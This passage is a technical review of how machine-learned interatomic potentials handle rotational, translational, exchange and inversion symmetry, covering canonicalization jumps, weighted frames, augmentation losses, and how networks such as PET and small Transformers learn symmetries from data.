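Boron trifluoride is a flat molecule with a boron atom at the center of an equilateral triangle of fluorine atoms. Its atoms spread equally in every direction within the plane, so no principal axis stands out there. If one fluorine moves outward by 0.001 Å, the longest axis points at that fluorine. If it moves inward by 0.001 Å instead, the longest axis lies at right angles to that direction. A difference of 0.002 Å therefore turns the standard pose by 90 degrees, and the network receives a different input, a triangle with a corner on the second axis instead of the first. Averaging over the signs of the axes doesn't help, because it only adds the same triangles pointing the opposite way.

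If an unconstrained network gives the two poses energies that differ by 10 meV, the energy jumps by that amount at a single point when a vibration carries the molecule straight through the symmetric shape. The slope on either side is unaffected, so the total energy of the simulation changes with no force to account for it. If the vibration narrowly misses the symmetric shape, the pose turns quickly instead of instantly, and the energy changes over a short distance. A change of 10 meV over 0.002 Å is a force of 5 eV/Å, more than 100 times the average force error of MD-ET.

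Puny and colleagues acknowledge the problem when spreads are nearly equal and note that exact ties are rare. Near-ties are more common in simulations, where atoms vibrate constantly. Local frames, which give every atom its own axes, can jump too. The earliest version of the DeepMD potential took each atom's axes from its two nearest neighbours. The axes jumped when two neighbours swapped places in the order of distance, and later versions dropped the method.

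Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that no rule can avoid the jumps once there are enough points. For n labelled points in d dimensions, with positions measured from a fixed centre, no continuous canonicalization exists for rotations if n ≥ d ≥ 2, or for rotations and reflections together if n > d ≥ 1. In three dimensions, a continuous rule is therefore impossible for rotations with three or more points, and for rotations and reflections together with four or more. With fewer points, a continuous rule exists. They leave open the case of unlabelled points, such as identical atoms.

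The proof uses algebraic topology, but two points in a plane, A and B, show the reason. Suppose a continuous rule gives every arrangement of the points a pose. If B stays at the centre and A moves once around it in a circle, the whole arrangement turns once, so the pose must turn once. The trip can then be repeated with A's circle slightly smaller and B fixed slightly further to one side each time, until A stays at the centre and B is fixed beside it. Nothing moves on this last trip, so the pose doesn't turn. The number of turns in a round trip is a whole number, so under a continuous rule small changes to the trip can't take it from one to zero, which means the rule must jump somewhere.

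The theorem applies to learned rules as well as hand-made ones. Kaba and colleagues prove that their method can approximate any equivariant function, but their proof requires continuity, and the theorem implies that this condition fails for most molecules. Ordinary frames have a similar problem. Dym and colleagues prove that for rotations in two dimensions, no finite frame keeps every continuous network continuous, and they conjecture the same for three dimensions.

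One way around the theorem is to let the choice of pose depend on f. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) does this and guarantees a continuous result. Suppose f outputs a score and the wrapper keeps the pose with the highest score. When the chosen pose switches, the old and new poses have equal scores, so the output doesn't jump. Its slope can still change abruptly at the switch, which would be a defect if f predicted an energy, because forces are computed from the energy's slope.

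Jumps may also make a network need more data. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between a model's training error and its error on new data. The bound grows with the number of small balls needed to cover all the inputs the network can receive. Putting inputs in a standard pose lowers that number, but never below its value for an averaged or constrained model. A discontinuous rule for choosing the pose can cancel the whole reduction by sending nearly identical inputs to distant poses. These are upper bounds and may be loose, as Sverdlov and colleagues say, but group averaging also beat canonicalization in several of their experiments.

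### Weights that remove the jumps

The fix is to average the network's output over several poses, giving each a weight that fades to zero before the pose becomes ambiguous. For points in a plane, Dym and colleagues rotate the arrangement to put each point in turn on the positive x-axis, run the network each time, and take a weighted average of the outputs. As a point nears the centre, its direction becomes unreliable, so its weight falls to zero. In the example with A and B, the weight shifts smoothly from A's pose to B's as A's circle shrinks. In three dimensions, a pair of points sets each pose, so n points need up to n(n − 1) runs.

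Weighted frames were also tested on a different symmetry, the order of points in a list, using images of handwritten digits turned into sets of 100 points. An ordinary network reached 25.5% accuracy, and sorting the points from left to right, a discontinuous canonicalization, raised this to 85.6%. A weighted frame reached 88.7% when averaging 25 samples at test time, but only 74.2% with one sample. Averaging 25 random orderings from the whole group gave 22.6%, because 25 samples are far too few for a group with 100! elements.

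Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2023), in *Smooth, exact rotational symmetrization for deep learning on point clouds*, had already built such a scheme for atoms, called ECSE, in the paper that introduced PET. Around atom i, every ordered pair of neighbours j and k defines a set of axes R, with the first axis pointing at j and the second perpendicular to both bonds. The model's answer for atom i is

Σ w R f(R⁻¹Aᵢ) / Σ w,

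summed over the pairs, where Aᵢ is the arrangement of neighbours. The weight w is a product of three factors. Two fall smoothly to zero as j or k approaches a cutoff distance, so an atom that drifts in or out causes no step. The third falls to zero as the two bonds line up, because parallel bonds don't define a set of axes. In boron trifluoride, all six ordered pairs around the boron contribute, and moving one fluorine by 0.002 Å barely changes any of their axes or weights.

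An atom with 50 neighbours has 2,450 ordered pairs, so Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti shrink the cutoff around each atom until it holds only a few neighbours. They trained PET with ordinary data augmentation and added ECSE only afterwards, which hardly changed the accuracy. The force error stayed at 23.1 meV/Å on a dataset of colliding molecules and went from 140.5 to 141.6 meV/Å on a varied set of crystals, a rise within the spread between training runs.

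### The price, and whether this is design

| Wrapper for rotations in 3D | Runs of the network | Exact? | Free of jumps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over a grid | 18 to 150 in Langer and colleagues' tests | no | yes |
| Principal-axis frame | 4, or 8 with reflections | yes | no |
| Canonicalization | 1, plus the choice of pose | yes | no |
| Weighted frame | up to n(n − 1) for n points | yes | yes |
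| ECSE | one per nearby pair of neighbours, for every atom | yes | yes |

The exact methods that need little compute make predictions that jump, and avoiding the jumps takes many runs of the network. If every run takes equally long, averaging over 36 orientations at every step would stretch ORB v3's 19 hours in Liu and colleagues' silicon test to about 28 days, over four times as long as the slowest constrained model needed. Averaging only at every tenth step would take about 3.6 days, still slower than the faster constrained models. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti's first implementation of ECSE, written for simplicity, made PET about 1,000 times slower, though it still needed much less compute than the quantum mechanical calculations.

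An exact wrapper counts as architectural design, even if the designer adds it after training. A model is constrained if it satisfies the symmetry for every setting of its weights, and the wrapped network does. The layers inside the wrapper can still use any operation and any existing software. Averaging a network over a grid of transformations reduces its equivariance error but leaves the model unconstrained.

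With message passing, the wrapper doesn't stay entirely outside the network. An atom's energy depends on messages from its neighbours, which depend on messages from theirs, and a simple wrapper has to recompute all of them in the axes of every atom within reach. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti suggest symmetrizing each message as it leaves an atom, which would avoid much of this recomputation. But the designer must then specify how to convert a message from one atom's axes to another's, and that rule becomes part of the layers. Bigi and colleagues left ECSE out of their PET models, the largest of which has 730 million parameters, and used the grid when they wanted less symmetry error.

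## How does a network learn a symmetry from data?

An unwrapped PET model has no equivariant layers, so it learns any rotational symmetry from data augmentation. The loss implicitly contains a term that penalizes broken symmetry, and for a squared error, a few lines of algebra isolate this term.

### What augmentation does to the loss

Take one training step, on a molecule x with correct answer y and a random rotation g. The loss for this step is

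‖f(gx) − ρ(g)y‖².

Rotating an error doesn't change its length, so we can turn both terms back to the original frame. Write z = ρ(g)⁻¹f(gx) for the turned-back output. The loss is then ‖z − y‖². If μ is the average of z over all rotations, then z − y = (z − μ) + (μ − y), and squaring gives

‖z − y‖² = ‖z − μ‖² + 2(z − μ)·(μ − y) + ‖μ − y‖².

Now average over rotations. The middle term vanishes, because z − μ averages to zero and μ − y is the same for every rotation. This leaves the split already seen in the two-atom example:

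average loss = ‖μ − y‖² + A²,

where A is the equivariance error of this molecule. The first term is the error of the rotation-averaged model, which is exactly equivariant. The second comes entirely from broken symmetry. A single training step sees only one rotation, but over many steps the updates follow the average, so augmentation pushes both terms down.

The two-atom model shows what happens without augmentation. Suppose every bond in the training data points along the vertical axis, and the network learns

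E(θ) = E₀ + ε(cos²θ − 1), with ε = 10 meV.

At θ = 0 the model's energy is exactly E₀, so the training loss is zero even though the energy still depends on direction. If the training bonds point in random directions, the same model has an average loss of 53 meV². About 44 meV² of that comes from the averaged model, whose energy is 6.7 meV too low, and 9 meV² comes from broken symmetry. Shrinking ε now lowers the training loss.

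*Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) states the same split, which is exact for squared error. Shen and colleagues extend it to other convex losses, such as cross-entropy. For these, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss, so they define the difference as the part due to broken symmetry.

### How quickly the broken symmetry shrinks

Shen and colleagues tracked the symmetry term's share of the loss on held-out data while training three networks, and reported that it fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. The share later rose again in some cases:

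| Network | Task | Early low point | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | forces on small molecules | 0.1% | rises to 0.3%, then ends below 0.1% |
| Proteína | turning random noise into protein backbones | 2% or less | 0.04% to 6% after a million steps, depending on the noise level |
| VoxMol | removing noise from molecules drawn on a 3D grid | about 2% | 5% to 10% after 50,000 steps |

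These shares are ratios of squared errors, so a share of 2% means the scatter over rotations is about 14% as large as the total error, and a share of 6% means it is about 24% as large.

The result for EScAIP is the least informative about unconstrained networks in general, because most of EScAIP is constrained. Its hidden features are rotation-invariant by design, and only the last step can break the symmetry. That step predicts the force on an atom by adding up the arrows e to its neighbours, with a separate set of learned weights for each coordinate:

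F_x = Σ e_x (w_x·h), F_y = Σ e_y (w_y·h), F_z = Σ e_z (w_z·h).

h is the list of invariant features for one neighbour. If w_x, w_y and w_z are equal, each arrow is multiplied by an invariant number and the force is exactly equivariant. If they differ, the network stretches the arrows more along one laboratory axis than another. Learning the symmetry therefore only requires the three weight vectors to become equal. Shen and colleagues prove that the symmetry term grows as the square of the difference between them, and the two rose and fell together during training.

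Proteína and VoxMol have to learn much more. Proteína works directly on the coordinates of noisy protein backbones and predicts how each atom should move to remove the noise. Its time variable t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished structure). The broken-symmetry share was lowest near t = 0 and highest at t = 0.9. An earlier analysis put the worst point at t = 0.5, but its measure of symmetry error did not account for the task getting easier as t approaches 1.

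Broken symmetry initially accounted for 80% of the loss of VoxMol, a convolutional network. The tests on VoxMol cover only 16 rotations, all made of quarter-turns that map the grid onto itself, so they don't measure how the network handles a 20-degree turn.

Symmetry error can make up a growing share of the total error even while the network becomes more symmetric. In VoxMol, the error of the averaged model kept falling after 50,000 steps, while the symmetry error levelled off or fell more slowly. The share's early low point therefore shows that a network learns rough symmetry much faster than it learns the task, but the remaining symmetry error may not stay negligible as the model becomes more accurate.

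To explain why networks learn the symmetry first, Shen and colleagues measured the curvature of the symmetry part and the main part of the loss with respect to the weights. They compared the condition number of each part, which is the ratio of its steepest curvature to its flattest. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so a large condition number makes it slow along the flat ones. After 500 training steps, the condition number of the symmetry part was about 1,000 times smaller than that of the main part for EScAIP, 100 times smaller for Proteína and 10 times smaller for VoxMol. They computed these numbers for a subset of 1,500 to 33,000 weights, so the results are only a rough guide to the whole network.

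The number of training steps mattered more than the number of different molecules. Proteína's symmetry error reached its low point after about the same number of steps whether the model trained on all 225,000 proteins (4% of one pass through the data) or on 0.1% of them (about 53 passes). This is likely because every step draws a new rotation, so training includes many rotations even when the dataset is small. But when EScAIP trained on only 500 or 5,000 structures, its symmetry error began to grow again as training went on.

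A network can produce a nearly symmetric output from hidden features that aren't symmetric. Shen and colleagues rotated a molecule and compared its hidden features in VoxMol with a rotated copy of the original molecule's features. The median cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.6, about the same as between two different molecules. A test of whether the features stay the same under rotation gave 0.64, against 0.58 for different molecules. VoxMol's hidden features therefore neither rotate with the molecule nor stay the same, but its later layers still produce a nearly symmetric output from them.

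### What a Transformer computes

In a small enough Transformer, researchers can see how the symmetry arises. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks with about 51,000 weights to recognize objects from the raw coordinates of points on their surfaces. The networks had no built-in symmetry except under reordering of the points.

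A Transformer layer lets each point gather information from all the others through attention. Point i, with feature vector xᵢ, gives point j the score

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀBxⱼ / √d,

where B is a learned matrix and d is the length of the feature vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores in each row into positive weights that add up to one, and point i receives a weighted sum of the other points' features.

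If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product xᵢ·xⱼ. Rotating or reflecting both vectors together leaves this product unchanged, so the attention weights are exactly invariant. This connects attention to the theorem of Villar and colleagues that every invariant function of a set of vectors can be written in terms of their dot products.

To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose two points lie in a plane at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and ignore the factor √d. If B is the identity, the first point scores 1 with itself and 0 with the second, so softmax gives it a weight of 0.73 on itself, and rotating the pair doesn't change that weight. If B is instead diagonal with entries 1 and 1.2, the weight is still 0.73 in the original position, but a quarter-turn moves the first point to (0, 1), which raises its score with itself to 1.2 and its weight on itself to 0.77.

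The identity is more than the network needs, though. Softmax depends only on differences between the scores in a row: the scores 1, 2 and 3 give the same weights as 3, 4 and 5. Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that a rotation R leaves the weights unchanged exactly when

xᵢᵀ(RBRᵀ − B)(xⱼ − xₖ) = 0

for all points i, j and k. This only has to hold for points that occur in the data. B can therefore be far from a multiple of the identity in directions where the data don't vary.

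After training with 16 rotated copies of each object, their networks' attention weights for new objects barely changed when the objects were rotated, as this account predicts.

For a vector output, the attention layer returns Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ are the weights and vⱼ are linearly transformed features of the points. This has the same form as Villar's formula for equivariant functions, a sum of vectors multiplied by invariant numbers. The output rotates with the input if the weights are invariant and the vⱼ rotate with the input. The second condition holds for every possible input only if the matrix that produces vⱼ is a multiple of the identity. When Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained networks to predict the direction perpendicular to a surface, the trained matrices did not have this form, but the dot products between the vⱼ hardly changed when test objects were rotated. This suggests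 that the vⱼ rotate approximately as they should on realistic data.

Equivariance is also easier to lose than invariance. Once a layer's features are invariant, later layers cannot make them depend on orientation. Equivariant features remain equivariant only if every later layer preserves equivariance, and the ordinary nonlinear layers after attention did so less well than the attention itself. This could be one reason why unconstrained potentials tend to be less symmetric for direct forces than for energies.

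Transformers handle other symmetries with other parts of the architecture. For translation, nearly all the attention in the first layer went to a single point, and often to the same point after the object had moved. The layer's output also pointed against the residual stream, the copy of the input that each layer adds its output to. Together this amounts to subtracting a landmark from every point. In matrix form, the layer computes X − ΛX, where the rows of X are the points and the rows of Λ are attention weights. If every point shifts by t, each row of ΛX also shifts by t, because the weights in a row add up to one, and the shift cancels. This requires that the weights don't change under the shift, but they can be very simple, since they only need to pick out a landmark. A network without the residual stream has nothing to subtract the landmark from, and one such network failed to combine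 translation invariance with good accuracy.

The networks handle changes of scale mainly through LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of each point's features and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the features by the same factor doesn't change its output. The residual stream skips this step and carries the original size forward. In the second layer, the trained networks produced attention outputs much larger than the residual stream, so the size-dependent part had little effect. Scale is a symmetry of object recognition but not of molecular energy, which changes when bonds stretch.

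Most of this evidence comes from patterns in trained networks. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also trained stripped-down networks with only the parts each mechanism needs, and these learned the symmetry. The researchers did not alter a mechanism inside a trained network to see whether the symmetry breaks, leaving that test to later work. The patterns remained when they added several kinds of position encoding on a toy dataset of Tetris-like shapes, but a potential like PET is a far larger network with a harder task.

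### Inside PET

Domina and colleagues examined PET's internals with a different tool. They trained the model from scratch for 2,000 epochs (passes through the data) on a varied set of molecules and materials to predict energies, direct forces and direct stresses. Stress measures how a crystal pulls or pushes on its boundaries. Its components split into a part of angular order 0, the pressure, and a part of order 2.

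PET's equivariance error was typically 10% of the total error for energies, 31% for direct forces and 26% for direct stress. Squaring these ratios gives about 1%, 10% and 7% of the squared error, which are roughly comparable with the shares that Shen and colleagues report. Broken symmetry therefore accounts for a share of the squared direct-force error about 100 times larger in PET than in EScAIP, which is also a Transformer-based potential that predicts direct forces. The datasets differ, but the main reason is probably that EScAIP's hidden layers are invariant by design and PET's aren't.

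To identify what kind of symmetry error a network makes, Domina and colleagues track an internal value or an output of the network as the input rotates. They split its variation into angular orders, much as a sound is split into frequencies. The value's mean square is the sum of the contributions from each order and parity. An invariant output would have only an order-0 part. In the two-atom model, the energy E₀ + ε cos²θ has an order-0 part, E₀ + ε/3, and an order-2 part, ε(cos²θ − 1/3), whose mean square is about 9 meV².

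With random weights, PET is strongly biased towards order 0, so its outputs hardly change when the molecule rotates. This helps with energies but is wrong for forces. For about the first 20 epochs of training, the predicted forces mostly did not rotate with the molecule. Then the order-0 part suddenly dropped and the order-1 part became dominant, as a force requires. Higher orders and components of the wrong parity also jumped, while the direction-dependent parts of the energy fell almost to zero. The order-2 part of the stress appeared only around epoch 200.

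The equivariance error for the stress rose early in training because the model began by predicting values close to zero, and zero is perfectly symmetric. An equivariance error can therefore be misleading on its own and is only informative alongside the model's total error.

PET receives the distance and the direction to each neighbour, which have orders 0 and 1. Its layers then change the mixture step by step:

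- A small network processes each neighbour separately. Its nonlinear functions create higher orders, but no wrong-parity components, since these need at least two arrows.
- The attention layers combine neighbours and do produce wrong-parity components, though weak ones. The features of individual bonds become particularly rich in high orders.
- When PET sums up the features from its message-passing rounds, most of what lies above order 2 disappears, along with nearly all the wrong-parity components.
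- Separate nonlinear layers for each output build up higher orders again, especially for forces.
- A final linear layer can't create new orders. It can only strengthen or weaken what it receives, so it works as a filter for the orders that the output needs.

PET thus learns approximate symmetry by letting unwanted orders through most of the network and filtering them out at the end. Its internal bias toward low orders fits the success of constrained models that stop at order 2. The same bias can make targets of high order or unusual parity hard for PET to learn.

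### Penalizing broken symmetry directly

If augmentation already penalizes the equivariance error, a designer can also increase the penalty. Adding γA² to the augmented loss gives

‖μ − y‖² + (1 + γ)A²,

so γ sets how much the training cares about symmetry compared with accuracy. Domina and colleagues used this loss to refit only PET's final linear layer, which has an exact solution after one pass through the training data. For most outputs the gain was modest, which suggests that augmentation had already done nearly all that this layer could do. The exception was the stress, the output that PET learned last, for which a heavier penalty halved the equivariance error and raised the total error by less than 1%.

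Penalizing the error throughout training would also affect the earlier layers, but it requires running the network on several rotated copies of each structure. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe a common symmetry loss that averages the task loss over M randomly rotated copies and adds the result to the original loss. For a squared error, the split implies that this is augmentation with more copies per step, not a new kind of constraint. Other symmetry losses compare the network's outputs with each other instead of with the correct answer.

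Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, apply the penalty to hidden features. Their model, TransIP, is an ordinary Transformer that computes the energy from a feature vector h(x) and gets the forces by differentiation. If the network were equivariant inside, rotating the molecule would change h(x) by a fixed rule. Nobody knows this rule in advance for an unconstrained network, so a second small network T learns it. The added loss is

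‖h(gx) − T(g, h(x))‖².

T receives the rotation and the features of the original molecule, and has to predict the features of the rotated one. T isn't used to predict energies or forces, so it doesn't slow down a simulation.

A network could satisfy this loss perfectly by copying the atoms' coordinates into h(x) and using T to rotate them. The layers that compute the energy would still have to learn that rotation doesn't change it, though the loss presumably makes this easier by making the effect of a rotation predictable.

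Elhag and colleagues tested whether TransIP's features change in a consistent way when molecules are rotated. For a given rotation, they looked for one orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection in feature space) that turns the features of 100 molecules into those of their rotated copies. A single matrix removed much of the difference between the two sets of features. TransIP's features therefore rotate roughly as those of a constrained network do, unlike VoxMol's.

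With 14 million weights and one million training molecules, TransIP had a force error of 255 meV/Å, against 600 for the same Transformer trained with plain augmentation. Its energy error was 58 meV per atom, against 120. With four million molecules, the gap narrowed for this small model but widened again for larger ones. All the models in the table below trained for five epochs on the four million molecules.

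| Weights | Force error, augmentation (meV/Å) | Force error, TransIP (meV/Å) | Energy error, augmentation (meV/atom) | Energy error, TransIP (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 180 | 147 | 23.5 | 22.3 |
| 85 million | 368 | 74 | 100 | 12.7 |
| 302 million | 485 | 58 | 120 | 10.5 |

The augmented models got worse as they got larger. Bigi and colleagues trained PET models with up to 730 million weights without this decline, so size alone can't explain it. The larger augmented Transformers were probably far from fully trained after five epochs, and the table mostly shows that the hidden-feature loss speeds up early training.

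After 80 epochs, the largest TransIP reached a force error of 14.7 meV/Å and an energy error of 1.6 meV per atom. The small conservative version of eSEN, a constrained model, had a lower force error (11.1) but a higher energy error (1.9). TransIP ran faster, at about 25,000 atoms per second against 15,000 for a small eSEN. For these long runs, Elhag and colleagues also gave TransIP the distances between atoms, which are invariant, so it no longer had to learn all of its symmetry from data. Their comparison includes no augmentation-only model trained for 80 epochs, so it is unclear how much of TransIP's advantage over augmentation would remain after full training.

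## Which symmetries can be learned, and which must be built in?

Designers of interatomic potentials mostly agree on which symmetries to leave to training. For example, *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026) builds translation and exchange symmetry into its potential, AllScAIP, and leaves rotation to be learned. Bigi and colleagues propose a simple rule that would justify this choice, based on how many transformed copies of a structure a network has to see.

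### Counting copies

The rule assumes that a potential changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 Å, so copies spaced about that far apart would cover the symmetry.

| Symmetry | Case | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | a repeating cell 10 Å wide | (10/0.1)³ = 10⁶ |
| Exchange | 30 neighbours of one atom | 30! ≈ 2.7 × 10³² |
| Rotation | neighbours up to 4 Å away | 4π(4)²/(0.1)² ≈ 20,000 |
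| Inversion | any structure | 2 |

Bigi and colleagues conclude that a network can learn rotation and inversion symmetry from augmented data, but not exchange or translation symmetry. For a molecule in open space, no finite number of shifted copies is enough to teach translation symmetry.

Energy conservation doesn't fit the table, because no transformation of the input produces a new training example for it. Bigi and colleagues instead count the conditions it imposes. If the forces are the slope of an energy, force component i must change with coordinate j at the same rate as force component j changes with coordinate i. Thirty atoms have 90 coordinates, for which Bigi and colleagues count 90 × 89 = 8,010 constraints. This counts every pair twice, so there are 4,005 conditions. They apply separately at every structure, so the number isn't comparable with a number of copies.

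The rotation figure is too low by the rule's own standard, because it counts only the places where one atom 4 Å from the centre can land. With that atom fixed, the rest of the neighbourhood can still turn about the line from the centre through it, and a turn of 0.025 radians moves an atom 4 Å from that line by 0.1 Å. That makes about 250 turns for each of the 20,000 directions, or five million rotations in all. Bigi and colleagues consider a million translations too many to be practical, so by the same standard five million rotations should be too many as well. But PET learned rotational symmetry, which suggests that the rule overestimates the difficulty.

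### Why far fewer copies can be enough

The rule treats a network as a lookup table, in which a copy is informative only about orientations within 0.1 Å of it. A network that fits smooth functions learns much more from each copy. In *Data Augmentation*, Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026) calculate how much more for a simple kind of fitting, in which the fitted function is a weighted sum of r fixed functions. If the invariant functions among these sums need only r_inv weights, then with n noisy examples the squared error is about r/n for an unrestricted fit and r_inv/n for a fit restricted to invariant functions.

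Now add copies of every example, made with the same set of |S| random transformations. For this kind of fitting, augmentation is equivalent to averaging the fitted function over those transformations. The average leaves the invariant part of the error alone and divides the square of the rest by |S|, so the error is about

r_inv/n + (r − r_inv)/(n|S|).

The second term falls below the first once |S| exceeds r/r_inv. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that roughly r/r_inv copies give the same rate of improvement with n as the whole group. If one set of transformations must work for every task, the number needed rises only by a logarithmic factor.

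Applied to a bond that can point in any direction, the ratio is easy to work out. There are (L+1)² independent functions of direction up to angular order L, and only the constant is invariant. For L = 8 the ratio is 81. To reach the 20,000 of the counting rule, L would have to be about 140. Domina and colleagues found that PET's dependence on orientation fades quickly with angular order, so a limit near 8 is much more realistic than one near 140. The same calculation works for the other symmetries:

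| Symmetry | Assumed limit on the functions | Copies by the 0.1 Å rule | Copies by r/r_inv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of one bond | angular order up to 8 | 20,000 | 81 |
| All rotations of a molecule | angular order up to 8 | 5 million | 969 |
| Exchange of 30 neighbours | sums of functions of two neighbours | 2.7 × 10³² | up to 870 |
| Inversion | none | 2 | 2 |

For functions of three neighbours at a time, the exchange figure rises to about 24,000, still far smaller than 30! itself. The factorial therefore makes exchange hard to learn only if the network's output depends on all 30 neighbours in a way that can't be broken into functions of a few at a time.

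These estimates assume a linear fit with fixed functions. A neural network learns its own functions, and nobody knows its r in advance. The theorem also covers only the error on the task. For exact invariance, Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that no strict subset of the group is enough if the functions are sufficiently rich.

Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, find a similar gap for test-time averaging. For a finite group and a rich enough set of functions, an exactly symmetric average needs a number of runs proportional to the size of the group, while shrinking the asymmetry by a fixed factor needs a number proportional to the logarithm of that size. For permutations of 30 neighbours, the logarithm is about 75. In their example with 100 rotations of the plane, averaging over five random rotations gives a nearly symmetric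 result.

The guarantee only limits asymmetry relative to its starting level, though, and it doesn't promise accuracy. Dym and colleagues averaged 25 random orderings for their sets of 100 points, which is too few even by this generous standard, since the logarithm of 100! is about 364.

The counting argument holds only at its extremes, where inversion needs very few copies and shifts over an unlimited range need infinitely many. In between, the number of copies is a poor guide to how hard a symmetry is to learn, and the usual division between built-in and learned symmetries depends more on how much computation it takes to build each one in. Subtracting positions gives exact translation symmetry and adding up messages gives exact exchange symmetry, both with very little computation, so learning them instead would save almost nothing. Among the symmetries of a molecule, only rotation takes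 substantial computation to build in, so designers are tempted to leave it out.

### A ranking from experiments

To test how well symmetries can be learned, Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained their two-layer Transformers on a limited number of transformed copies of each object, varying the number of copies and the symmetry group. They measured accuracy on transformed test objects and how much the predicted class probabilities changed when an object was transformed.

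One dataset consisted of points on ten kinds of everyday object. The other had five shapes: a sphere, a torus, a double torus, two separate spheres and two linked tori. The five shapes differ in how many holes and pieces they have and in whether the pieces are linked. An invertible linear map can stretch or shear a shape but can't change any of these properties, so the correct label stays the same.

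The results fell into three levels:

- Translation, rotation and uniform scaling were easiest. On the everyday objects, translation and scaling needed only a few copies, and rotation needed more.
- Combinations were harder, both rotation with translation and rotation with translation and scaling.
- General linear maps, which change angles, were hardest. Accuracy stayed lower and predictions less stable even with many copies.

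Translation was among the easiest symmetries to learn in this experiment, whereas Bigi and colleagues call it impossible to learn. Santos-Escriche and colleagues drew the training and test shifts from the same limited range, so their networks didn't have to handle an unbounded range of shifts. The networks also learned to subtract a landmark point, which works for any shift, so they didn't have to learn each shifted copy separately.

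The difficulty of learning combined symmetries is more surprising, because a function that is exactly invariant under rotation and under translation is automatically invariant under both together. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest three causes. First, rotations have three parameters, rotations with translations have six, and adding scale makes seven, so the same number of transformed copies covers the larger group more thinly. Second, rotation, translation and scaling require different things from the same attention and residual pathways. Third, a learned invariance is only approximate, so errors from rotating and shifting can add up. The researchers gave the networks more attention heads, which could have let each head specialize in one symmetry, but this didn't help much.

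General linear maps are probably so much worse because they lack simple invariants. The number of parameters can't fully explain the gap, since these maps have nine and the combination with scale already has seven. For rotation, a Transformer can rely on dot products, which its attention scores come close to computing. A general linear map can turn any three independent vectors into any other three independent vectors, so no useful invariant exists until the network combines at least four points. One such invariant is a ratio of two volumes, which is far from what a single attention score computes.

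These networks were very small and only classified shapes. A much larger Transformer might close some of the gaps. However, the link between difficulty and the number of arrows a network has to combine also appears in PET, which is larger and works on molecules.

### Targets that PET struggles to learn

PET's internal features contain little pseudoscalar or high-angular-order content, so Domina and colleagues designed two stress tests to see whether PET can learn such targets.

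The target in one test was a pseudoscalar, computed by adding up signed volumes v₁·(v₂×v₃) over triplets of bonds in bromochlorofluoromethane, a molecule with a carbon atom bonded to four different atoms. The dataset had 1,000 slightly distorted copies of the molecule in different orientations.

For about 120 epochs, PET's test error and equivariance error stayed flat, and the mirror-odd part of its features remained almost zero. Then the mirror-odd features grew suddenly throughout the later layers, and both errors fell steeply. Domina and colleagues compare this to grokking, a delayed jump in performance seen in other networks, except that here the training error was stuck too.

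The counting rule measures how hard it is to make an output invariant. By that measure, inversion should have been the easiest symmetry, because it needs only two copies. But to predict a target that changes sign under inversion, the network has to construct a kind of feature that it doesn't start with. PET receives vectors, and the simplest pseudoscalar it can build from them is a triple product.

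A toy model shows how this produces a plateau. Suppose a network learns the number 1 as a product of three weights, abc, by gradient descent on (1 − abc)². The slope with respect to a is proportional to bc, so it is tiny when all three weights start small. The weights take about 5 units of training time to start growing rapidly if each starts at 0.1, and about 50 if each starts at 0.01. A single weight trained directly on the same target gets 86% of the way there in one unit. Domina and colleagues give essentially this explanation for PET: the mirror-odd features start so weak that their gradients are weak too, until they pass a threshold and reinforce themselves.

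In the other test, PET had to predict an angular-order-8 part of the electron density of small organic molecules. Its error did not improve in 2,000 epochs. The network learned to output zeros, which minimized its loss given the features it had. Its equivariance error therefore fell, although it had learned nothing about the target.

The remedy was small. Domina and colleagues replaced PET's usual inputs, the distance and direction to each neighbour, with spherical harmonics of the direction, scaled by powers of the distance, up to a chosen maximum order:

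| Highest order in the input | Smallest number of input features to multiply to reach order 8 | Result after 2,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard PET) | 8 | not learned |
| 2 | 4 | not learned |
| 4 | 2 | learned |
| 8 | 1 | learned |

The middle column follows from the rule that the order of a tensor product is at most the sum of the orders of the features it combines. PET's nonlinear layers can produce high orders in other ways, but evidently too weakly. Across this test and the pseudoscalar test, PET had no trouble with products of one or two input features, learned a product of three after a delay, and failed with four or more. The two tests used different data, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

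The modified PET is still unconstrained. Giving it the right features was enough, with negligible extra computation. This approach falls between building in a symmetry and leaving it entirely to training. It matters for properties with mirror-odd parts, which Domina and colleagues say include the magnetic shielding measured in nuclear magnetic resonance and the different absorption of left- and right-handed light.

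### When breaking the symmetry lowers the loss

In all the cases so far, breaking the symmetry raises a network's training loss, but with the usual training method for electron wavefunctions, breaking it lowers the loss.

A wavefunction ψ assigns a number to every arrangement of a set of particles, and its square gives the probability of finding them there. Electrons are fermions. If two electrons with the same spin trade places, ψ must change sign:

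ψ(r₂, r₁) = −ψ(r₁, r₂).

Antisymmetry is an equivariance in which ρ(g) is +1 or −1. Bosons are particles whose wavefunction stays the same when two of them are exchanged.

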